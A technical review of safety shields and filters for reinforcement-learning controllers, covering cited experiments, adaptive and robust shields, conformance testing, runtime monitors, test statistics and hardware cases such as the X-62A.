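In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained PPO agents with and without shields on two grid tasks, averaging five runs per setting. In the first task, the agent could slip into lava. With shields that permitted a risk of 1 or 0.1 per cent, the agent earned high reward early in training. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the second task, an adversary patrolled the route. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid being caught.

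Both grid tasks have a short list of actions, and the shield masked the unsafe ones before the agent chose, so there was no action aliasing. An agent with continuous actions may gain less from a shield that projects unsafe actions onto safe ones. It also needs to train with the shield. In *FAITH*, return fell when the filter was left out of policy training. Safety also declined slightly, possibly because more unsafe proposals entered the data and made the filter harder to learn.

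### Why published results seem to disagree

The case against shields is that usable shields are conservative, unsafe exploration can provide information, and the policy with the highest return may be unsafe. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that helps separate these effects. In their gravity task, an agent earns reward at checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are riskier. The task has 2,000 states, and they trained each version 100 times with Q-learning.

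| Shield | Average return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Computed from learned probabilities | 8.27 | about 4% |

The learned shield scores 22 points lower than no shield. About 10 of these points are lost even when the shield has the true probabilities, so that part of the loss comes mainly from not crashing in almost every episode. The other 12 are lost because the probabilities are uncertain. The split is approximate, since all three figures come from trained policies, not the best possible ones.

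Oh and colleagues compare a perfect shield with the best safe policy. Critics often compare a conservative shield with an unrestricted policy, so both sides can be right. The two sides disagree about how close a practical shield can come to a perfect one, and about whether a learner needs unsafe experience.

A high return can also be a sign that the shield is not working. In another task from Brorholt and colleagues, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip into an unsafe state. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead gave a return of 5.12 with no unsafe episodes. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the return was 9.57, but 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield.

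### The value of unsafe exploration

If the safety model is correct and the shield stays on, the learner does not need to experience crashes, because the shielded system never crashes. Unsafe exploration can help when the model is uncertain or when the policy must later work without the shield.

Mani, Mai and colleagues argue in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) that heavy penalties for early violations can trap a learner in a poor solution and keep it away from risky areas with high rewards. This objection applies less to shields, which can block an action without lowering the reward, unless the builder penalises the shield's corrections too heavily.

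A shield that learns its own model can block the actions that would give it the data it needs. Brorholt and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish a dangerous action from one that the learner has rarely tried. They therefore let the learner ignore the shield on the 5 per cent of steps when it explores at random. In two of their five tasks, limiting exploration to permitted actions kept the learner from finding better routes. Ignoring the shield on these steps is acceptable when occasional failures do little harm, but it removes the safety guarantee during training.

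A machine that must not fail has to collect its data inside the known safe set. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a two-phase method. The learner first visits safe states from which an action might lead to uncertified states, starting with the most uncertain. Once the uncertainty is low enough, it pursues reward within the certified set. Hashimoto and colleagues keep using the old shield until a larger candidate set passes a test on separate data.

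In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) examine how far the safe zone can grow during exploration. Their method alternates between finding the largest zone that is safe under the current model and improving the model with data from that zone. They prove that the zone never shrinks and that the process converges to an equilibrium. On classic control tasks, it converged in a few iterations without safety violations. The final zone may still be smaller than the true safe set, because some uncertainty might only disappear with data from outside the zone.

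### Tightening the model during operation

If the shield is conservative because one physical quantity is uncertain, the machine can measure that quantity while it runs. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the designer proves in advance that the shield is safe for every value of a bound on that quantity, so the program can later tighten the bound without a new proof.

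For the cart, let b be a braking rate that the brakes are certain to achieve. The safety condition is

p + v²/(2b) ≤ 10

Raising b enlarges the safe set without making any safe state unsafe. Suppose the shield starts with b = 1.6 and the cart measures its full braking with a random error of 0.2 m/s² (one standard deviation). The average of 16 measurements then has a standard error of 0.05 m/s². To keep the chance of overestimating the braking to 0.1 per cent, the program subtracts 3.09 × 0.05, or about 0.155, from the average. If the average is 1.96, b rises to 1.80, and the cart may coast at p = 6 and v = 3, where it previously had to slow down.

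Each estimate uses up part of a safety budget, the total permitted probability that a bound is wrong. Feng and colleagues prove that a whole run is safe with probability at least one minus this budget. The program may not reuse a measurement in a later estimate. The policy can decide when to average measurements and how many to use, but it cannot see their values first, since it could otherwise select those that happen to be favorable.

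The experiments tested the method with soft actor-critic (SAC) on simulated trains, a robot and an aircraft, using three random seeds. The fixed shield in the table never tightened its bounds, although its policy received the same estimates as an input.

| Task | Return without shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
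| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on smooth tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing. The adaptive shield recovered about half of the lost return on the hilly track and most or all of it elsewhere. The difference was clearest with the robot, which could not cross the river under the fixed shield because that shield never learned where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

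The choice of statistical inequality can determine whether adaptation is worthwhile. On the hilly track, the researchers calculated the error margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. With the looser Chebyshev inequality, the return was 5.4, no better than with the fixed shield. The timing of the estimates also affects the return. Averaging at every step gave a return of 9.6 on irregular tracks but only 6.4 on smooth ones with noisy sensors, while averaging every 20 steps gave 8.5 and 8.7, respectively. A learned schedule gave 9.1 on both.

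A strict safety budget has only small drawbacks. In the cart example, lowering the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in ten million requires only 2.8 times as many measurements for the same margin. A budget of 10 per cent per episode raised the return on smooth tracks to 10.2, but the train crashed 124 times during training.

The guarantee holds only if the unknown quantities behave as the model specifies. If the cart's program treats the braking rate as constant, the learned value of b is no longer valid once the pads wear or the track gets wet.

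### Reducing uncertainty with samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses systems whose transition probabilities are unknown. The safety model must have finitely many states, so a designer would have to divide the cart's positions and speeds into cells before applying the method's three steps.

1. It samples every action in every state many times in a simulator.
2. For each transition, it computes an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence.
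3. It builds a shield that meets the safety requirement for the worst probabilities in these intervals.

The shield is very conservative when it has few samples. Suppose each confidence interval has a 0.001 per cent chance of being wrong, and an action has never led to failure in the samples. After 10 samples, the shield must still allow for a failure probability of up to 70 per cent. This falls to 11 per cent after 100 samples and 0.06 per cent after 20,000.

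The experiments used PPO on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The return was low with few samples, and in some cases no shield could meet the safety requirement, but with many samples the return came close to that of a shield that used the true probabilities. A shield based on the most likely probabilities often earned a higher return when samples were few, but it frequently missed the required level of safety. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes per run, so the proof is better evidence of a low failure rate than the tests are.

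The shield also avoids the limit that Heck and colleagues proved for probabilistic shields. Here the policy must explicitly divide its remaining risk among the possible next states at each step. In their coin-toss example, the policy can assign all the permitted risk to one of the two states, and the shield then blocks the fatal action in the other.

With 6,000 cells and five accelerations, the cart's coarse grid would need 600 million samples to cover each cell-acceleration pair 20,000 times. Many of these samples would involve dangerous actions, so the sampling should be done in a simulator, and the resulting probabilities are only as accurate as the simulator.

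### Computing time and engineering effort

The computing time a shield adds depends mainly on how it checks an action. The adaptive shields from Feng and colleagues, which evaluate a formula, added 2.5 to 14.3 per cent to training time, or 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step. Most of this time went on estimating the bounds, and the program was unoptimised. Predictive filters add far more, as the drone training by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues showed. The time per check is worth measuring separately from total training time, because the shield continues to check actions in operation.

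Pranger and Könighofer attribute the limited use of shields to the engineering work involved. Users needed expertise in formal modelling and had to connect a command-line tool to their training program themselves. Their Python library, TempestPy, computes a shield from a model and adds it to a standard training environment. It generates the model automatically for their grid worlds, but users must still write one for other environments. It also processes states one at a time, which limits it to small state spaces.

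For continuous systems, a designer may have to supply a proof. The case studies from Feng and colleagues required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed only trivial guidance. An experienced user could complete the other five in under an hour, not counting the time to devise the model and its safety condition.

One shield can serve many tasks, which spreads this overhead across them. A learned filter may also be reusable. In the *FAITH* experiments, a new PPO policy trained behind the finished filter did about as well as the policy trained alongside the filter.

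### When constrained learning is enough

Constrained learning needs tuning, though it requires neither a safety model nor a backup controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) included PPO with an automatically adjusted penalty as a baseline. At one cost limit, raising the step size of this adjustment from 0.01 to 0.15 reduced the return from 0.607 to zero. Testing each setting on a real machine would require another training run, with its own safety violations.

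Direct comparisons between shields and other methods are rarely on equal terms. Goodall and Belardinelli's Gaussian-process shield was safer than PPO with an adjustable penalty but sometimes earned far less reward, and it had the advantage of a backup controller and an invariant set computed in advance.

Constrained learning is a reasonable choice when the requirement is a limit on an average, such as average energy use or wear, because a shield that enforced a fixed limit at every step would be stricter than necessary. Constrained learning also suits systems that train entirely in simulation, if their failures in operation do little damage or an independent emergency stop prevents serious harm. A shield's guarantee means little when nobody can put credible bounds on the machine's behaviour. If failures could injure someone, however, the lack of such bounds is a reason to keep the learner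 off the real machine.

The two methods can also work together. For example, a shield could stop the cart before the wall while a constraint limits average brake wear.

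## Testing a shielded system and finding its faults

A safety proof applies to a model, and most reported returns are measured in a simulator. Anyone deciding whether to accept a shielded machine must therefore check whether the model, software and hardware match, and find out what the machine does when they don't.

### Evidence to ask for

A reviewer should ask the builder for six things:

1. The written requirement, in terms that a recording can settle. For the cart this is p ≤ 10 at all times, plus the permitted risk if it is not zero.
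2. The safety model and its disturbance bounds, with the recordings behind each bound. A claim that the brakes deliver at least 1.6 m/s² should come with the loads, temperatures and track conditions of the test stops.
3. The proof or certificate, with its assumptions and the software version it covers.
4. The longest time the shield took to answer on the machine's own computer, and what the machine does when an answer is late.
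5. The system's behaviour outside the safe set, where the proof no longer applies.
6. Test results for the policy alone, the shield alone and both together.

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, tested learned driving policies behind a safety filter, using roundabout traffic recorded from 1,264 human-driven vehicles. The filtered policies never collided, and their median travel time was 14 per cent shorter than the human drivers'. However, the safety guarantee holds only for a simplified motion model at the sampling instants, and it assumes that vehicles exchange their states and routes reliably and without delay. A real fleet would need separate evidence that it stays safe when radio messages are delayed.

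The fifth item matters because a machine can start outside the safe set or be pushed out of it. At 7.75 metres and 4 m/s, the cart is certain to hit the wall, but full braking cuts the impact speed to 2.6 m/s. In such states, Pranger and Könighofer's tool automatically permits only the least risky actions. Other software might stop with an error or send the policy's proposed action to the machine, so the reviewer should test such a state in simulation.

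Running the policy without the shield, in simulation, shows how much the policy depends on it. Running the shield with a random or adversarial policy shows whether it can protect the machine without help from the policy. Paired runs give the clearest comparison, because overall averages would hide any failures that the shield causes. In tests of cruise control, *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) repeated each episode with and without the filter, using the same policy, starting state and random seed. The best version of the filter made 1,286 unsafe episodes safe and no safe episode unsafe. For each trial, the program also logged the solver's status, any use of the fallback, the correction, the remaining margin and the computing time. The filter received the simulator's exact state, so the results don't cover sensor errors.

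Evaluations should also report a combined figure for task success and safety. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a shield for robot arms cut collisions from 66 to 27 per cent of episodes, while task success stayed near 62 per cent. The share of episodes that succeeded without a collision rose from 29 to 50 per cent. About 11 per cent of shielded episodes therefore counted as successes even though the arm had hit something.

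### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe action found | state outside the safe set; conflicting rules; solver failure; rounding | repeat the check offline with a slower, exact method | safe starting states; consistent rules; a stored backup plan |
| High intervention rate late in training | action aliasing; best actions at the edge of the safe set; conservative shield | measure the corrections and simulate the blocked actions | squared penalty; better bounds; none if corrections are small and harmless |
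| Violations despite a proof | motion outside the model; wrong or old readings; faulty code | replay the log step by step | wider bounds, or repair of the faulty part |
| Good return only with the shield on | policy never experienced the results of its unsafe proposals | compare both versions in simulation | leave the shield on, or retrain with a larger penalty |
| Late answers | hard optimisation problems; other programs on the same computer | log the time and state of every check | a timer that starts the backup plan; a faster check |
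| Robot stands still | bounds too wide; weak backup controller; short horizon; heavy penalty | list the safe actions at standstill | measure the uncertain quantity; improve the backup controller; lower the penalty |

After a violation, the reviewer can replay the log and ask three questions about each step:

1. Was the measured state in the safe set?
2. Did the motor receive exactly the action that the shield had released?
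3. Did the next measured state lie within the model's prediction?

The first "no" shows where to look for the fault. A "no" to the second question often means that another component changed the command after the shield. Suppose a smoothing program averages the last two commands. The cart has just accelerated at 0.28 m/s² and now has to brake fully at 7.535 metres, but the motor receives −0.86 m/s² instead of −2 m/s². Half a second later, the cart's resting point is at 10.83 metres, even though the shield and its proof were correct.

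Collision counts alone cannot reveal excessive caution, because a robot that never moves can have a perfect safety record. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) trained a simulated cruise control with a verified shield and tested it from 12,848 starting states. It never crashed, but after 100,000 training steps it fell so far behind in 12,375 cases that it lost the car ahead. Without the shield, it crashed from 10,492 of the same states. Comparing travel times, as Xu and colleagues did, can rule out excessive caution.

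### Faults that a proof on paper misses

The shield acts on measurements, which can be wrong. Suppose the cart's position reading can be off by 5 centimetres and its speed reading by 0.05 m/s. With readings of p = 6 and v = 3, the cart may really be at 6.05 metres and moving at 3.05 m/s. If the shield ignores this and allows an acceleration of 0.28 m/s², the cart could come to rest at 10.15 metres. If the shield checks the worst state that fits the readings, it lowers the limit to 0.11 m/s².

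Some errors grow with time. In *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026), a factory robot estimates its position from measured acceleration, and its monitor must account for sensor noise in the same calculation. A constant acceleration error of 0.005 m/s² shifts the position estimate by 9 metres after one minute.

A shield can also rely on the same faulty sensor as the policy. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter using the planner's corrupted camera stream can repeat the planner's error. According to *Physical AI* (2026), shared sensing, model or timing faults can defeat both the check and the fallback, so engineers must test the parts separately and together. One such test, done without a solid wall, freezes the cart's position reading at 6 metres while the cart keeps moving.

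A sensor reading that was correct when taken can be out of date by the time the shield uses it. If the reading is 0.1 seconds old, a cart moving at 3 m/s is already 30 centimetres past the measured position. The shield should therefore record the time of each measurement, predict the state at the moment its command will take effect, and start the safety check from that predicted state.

Logs taken only at the shield's sampling times miss violations that occur between them, so tests need a faster, independent sensor. The simulator may miss these violations too. Xu and colleagues' model uses Euler steps, which hold the speed constant during each interval. Under full acceleration from p = 6 and v = 3, an Euler step of half a second puts the cart at 7.5 metres instead of 7.75.

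Rounding can also cause faults. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, which is enough for the cart's position but not for a clock that counts seconds since the machine was switched on. After 12 days, such a clock advances in steps of 0.0625 seconds, and a cart at 3 m/s travels 19 centimetres in each step. Rounding also matters at the edge of the safe set. Full braking leaves the resting point unchanged, so a cart with its resting point at the 10-metre limit can fail the check because of an error in the last digit. The designer can compute the set for a limit of 9.99 metres and let the backup controller act whenever the check fails.

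Ordinary programming errors can make a correct shield fail. Users of Pranger and Könighofer's tool write a function that translates each observation into a state of the safety model. If that function swaps two coordinates or confuses units, the shield checks the wrong state. Tests with known answers catch many such errors. For example, at p = 6 and v = 3, the cart's shield must accept 0.25 m/s² and reject 0.30 m/s².

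Finally, the machine changes as its parts wear. Conformance tests and run-time monitors can detect when a bound no longer holds.

### Conformance testing

A conformance test compares recordings of the real machine with the safety model's predictions. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) call the required relation reachset conformance, which means that at every time step, the model's range of outputs must contain every output the real system can produce.

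1. Record the machine's starting state, commands and measurements.
2. Give the model the same starting state and commands, and compute the range of outputs that its bounds allow at each time step.
3. Reject the model if any measurement lies outside its range.
4. If the builder then widens the bounds, repeat the test with new recordings.

Suppose the cart's model allows braking rates from 1.6 to 2 m/s². After one second of full braking from 6 metres and 3 m/s, the cart should be between 8.0 and 8.2 metres and moving at 1.0 to 1.4 m/s. A reading of 1.6 m/s would refute the model, because errors of 0.05 m/s in each of the first and last speed readings could account for a reading of at most 1.5 m/s.

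Lützow and Althoff point out that a finite number of recordings can check conformance but not prove it. The choice of recordings matters as much as their number, because a well-trained policy seldom brakes hard and its logs may contain few of the emergency stops on which the proof depends. The builder has to record those stops separately.

Engineers also have to repeat the test after design changes. Lützow and colleagues propose keeping the model's equations and updating only its bounds. When they changed the brake controller, they had just one new recording, so they required the new bounds to be at least 99 per cent as large as the old ones. As engineers collect more recordings of the changed system, they can give the old data less weight. Before they have any, they can widen the bounds by judgement, but this gives no statistical guarantee.

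A builder can also test components separately. Lützow and colleagues prove that if each component's model conforms, so does the combined model, whether the components work in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A supplier could therefore test a hydraulic unit before the car is built. However, the combined model is more conservative, since its predictions are usually wider than those of a model fitted to the whole system.

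### Monitors that compare observed and modelled motion

A run-time monitor makes this comparison while the machine is working. Fulton and Platzer derive two monitors from a verified model with a theorem prover. The controller monitor checks whether an action is one that the proof allows, which is the job of a shield. The model monitor checks whether the model can explain the motion just observed. For the cart, with speed readings accurate to 0.05 m/s, it could test

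|v′ − v − 0.5a| ≤ 0.1

If the brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2, the cart is moving 0.2 m/s faster than expected after half a second of full braking, which triggers the alarm. In the earlier crash with weak brakes, the alarm would have gone off at the first braking step, when the cart could no longer stop before the wall. A brief brake test far from the wall would have triggered it in time.

Smaller deviations take longer to detect. Brakes that deliver 1.85 m/s² leave a difference of only 0.075 m/s per step, which passes the test. Over three braking steps the difference grows to 0.225 m/s, while the combined error in the first and last readings is still at most 0.1 m/s.

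After an alarm, the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. Fulton and Platzer then let the learner choose any action. When they randomly shifted the simulated car's relative position with 5 per cent probability, between 3 and 7 starting states led to a crash under their policies, compared with more than 10,500 under ordinary Q-learning. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) instead has the robot perform a fail-safe action such as stopping, which is easier to justify for a machine that can safely stand still.

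Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) monitor a learned barrier without a model of the motion in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. Their barrier B is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must never rise. In the simplest version, the monitor divides the current value of B by its starting value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α. If the barrier is valid, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most α, however often the monitor checks.

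With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0.05, the alarm sounds when B reaches 0.5, half the unsafe level. With a starting value of 0.2, it sounds only when B reaches 2, so the machine could already be in an unsafe state. The main method therefore adapts to recent changes in B, so that it can still detect a rise after an earlier fall.

Cao and colleagues tested this method on a robot arm with injected faults, such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When each alarm triggered a protective stop, the number fell to 19. The monitor raised no alarms in the fault-free runs, although the chosen threshold allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 27 per cent. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough data to raise an alarm. Such a monitor can also miss a brief crossing between two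 samples.

The monitor needs its own specification. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), this should state the assumption the monitor checks, the signal and update rate, the alarm threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for confirming the event. The paper also lists frequent filter activation as a possible sign of shrinking safety margins, so a rising intervention rate in service is a reason to inspect the machine even if nothing has gone wrong.

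### How much testing can establish

Suppose each episode fails independently with probability q. The chance that n episodes all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Episodes without failure | 95% upper bound per episode | Time for 10-second episodes |
|---|---|---|
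| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.8 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 35 days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 347 days |

A single failure raises the number of episodes needed for the one-in-a-million bound to about 4.7 million. The reviewer must fix the number of episodes and the acceptable number of failures before testing starts, because a builder who keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

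The episodes must also be independent and resemble real use. A thousand runs with one cart on one afternoon share the same brake pads, temperature and track. Retraining the policy or changing the software creates a new combined system, so its episode count starts again. A simulator can run 3 million episodes quickly, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) conclude in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that extremely reliable systems would need infeasible amounts of testing. This is the practical reason to use a proof, since tests then only have to check its assumptions, which is easier. Measurements are more informative for this than a count of crashes. If the proof assumes that the brakes achieve at least 1.6 m/s², a thousand stops of at least 1.95 m/s² would leave a comfortable margin, while a weakest stop of 1.61 m/s² would leave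 almost none, even with no crashes in either case.

### Searching for violations

Random tests rarely reach unusual combinations of conditions. Suppose a bug appears only within a 5-centimetre range of positions and a 0.05 m/s range of speeds. If the tester draws positions uniformly from 0 to 10 metres and speeds uniformly from 0 to 6 m/s, one test in 24,000 starts there on average. An adversarial search looks for such cases deliberately.

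1. The tester lists what may vary: the starting state, disturbances, sensor errors, delays and the policy's proposals.
2. A program simulates a run and records the smallest safety margin, which for the cart is the smallest value of 10 − p.
3. An optimiser changes the conditions to make this margin smaller, and the program repeats the run.
4. The search ends when the margin becomes negative or the computing budget runs out.

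The tester can also train a second policy that is rewarded only for breaking the safety requirement. A hard guarantee covers every policy, so the shield must keep this one safe too.

The search should first stay within the stated bounds. Any violation there means that the proof, the code or the simulator is wrong. The tester can then search beyond the bounds to find which assumption fails first and by how much. A search that finds no failures does not yield a failure rate, because the optimiser did not choose its cases at random, and it may have missed a failure.

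### Two hardware cases

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test learned agents as pilots. The Air Current reports that its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. It says this system was first proven in the late 1990s and stayed the same when the aircraft received new computers for machine learning in 2022. Learned agents flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours that December, according to Aerospace Testing International's *VISTA X-62 fighter flies for 17 hour during test*. They later flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet. Edwards Air Force Base says that programme involved 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

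With so many changes, the 21 flights did not all test the same policy. Even if they had, 21 flights without an accident would support an upper bound of only 13 per cent on the risk of an accident per flight. The safety trips stayed the same while the agents changed, so engineers could build up experience with them. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the design of the trips allowed updated agents to fly again within hours. Engineers also corrected and reloaded code within hours during missile evasion tests in 2025, which covered over 100 test points, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). To judge the safety trips themselves, a reviewer would also want to know the number of trips per flight hour and the cause of each.

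Corsi and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and moved it to a real wheeled indoor robot without retraining. The robot chooses from a short list of actions. Before deployment, a verifier identified the sensor readings for which the policy's final network always acts safely, up to a small statistical error. The shield checks actions only for the remaining readings. In simulation, the shielded policies had no safety violations in any of the three test environments, and the shield rarely changed an action. Those results do not establish the real robot's failure rate. Even 20 collision-free runs on the robot would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 14 per cent.
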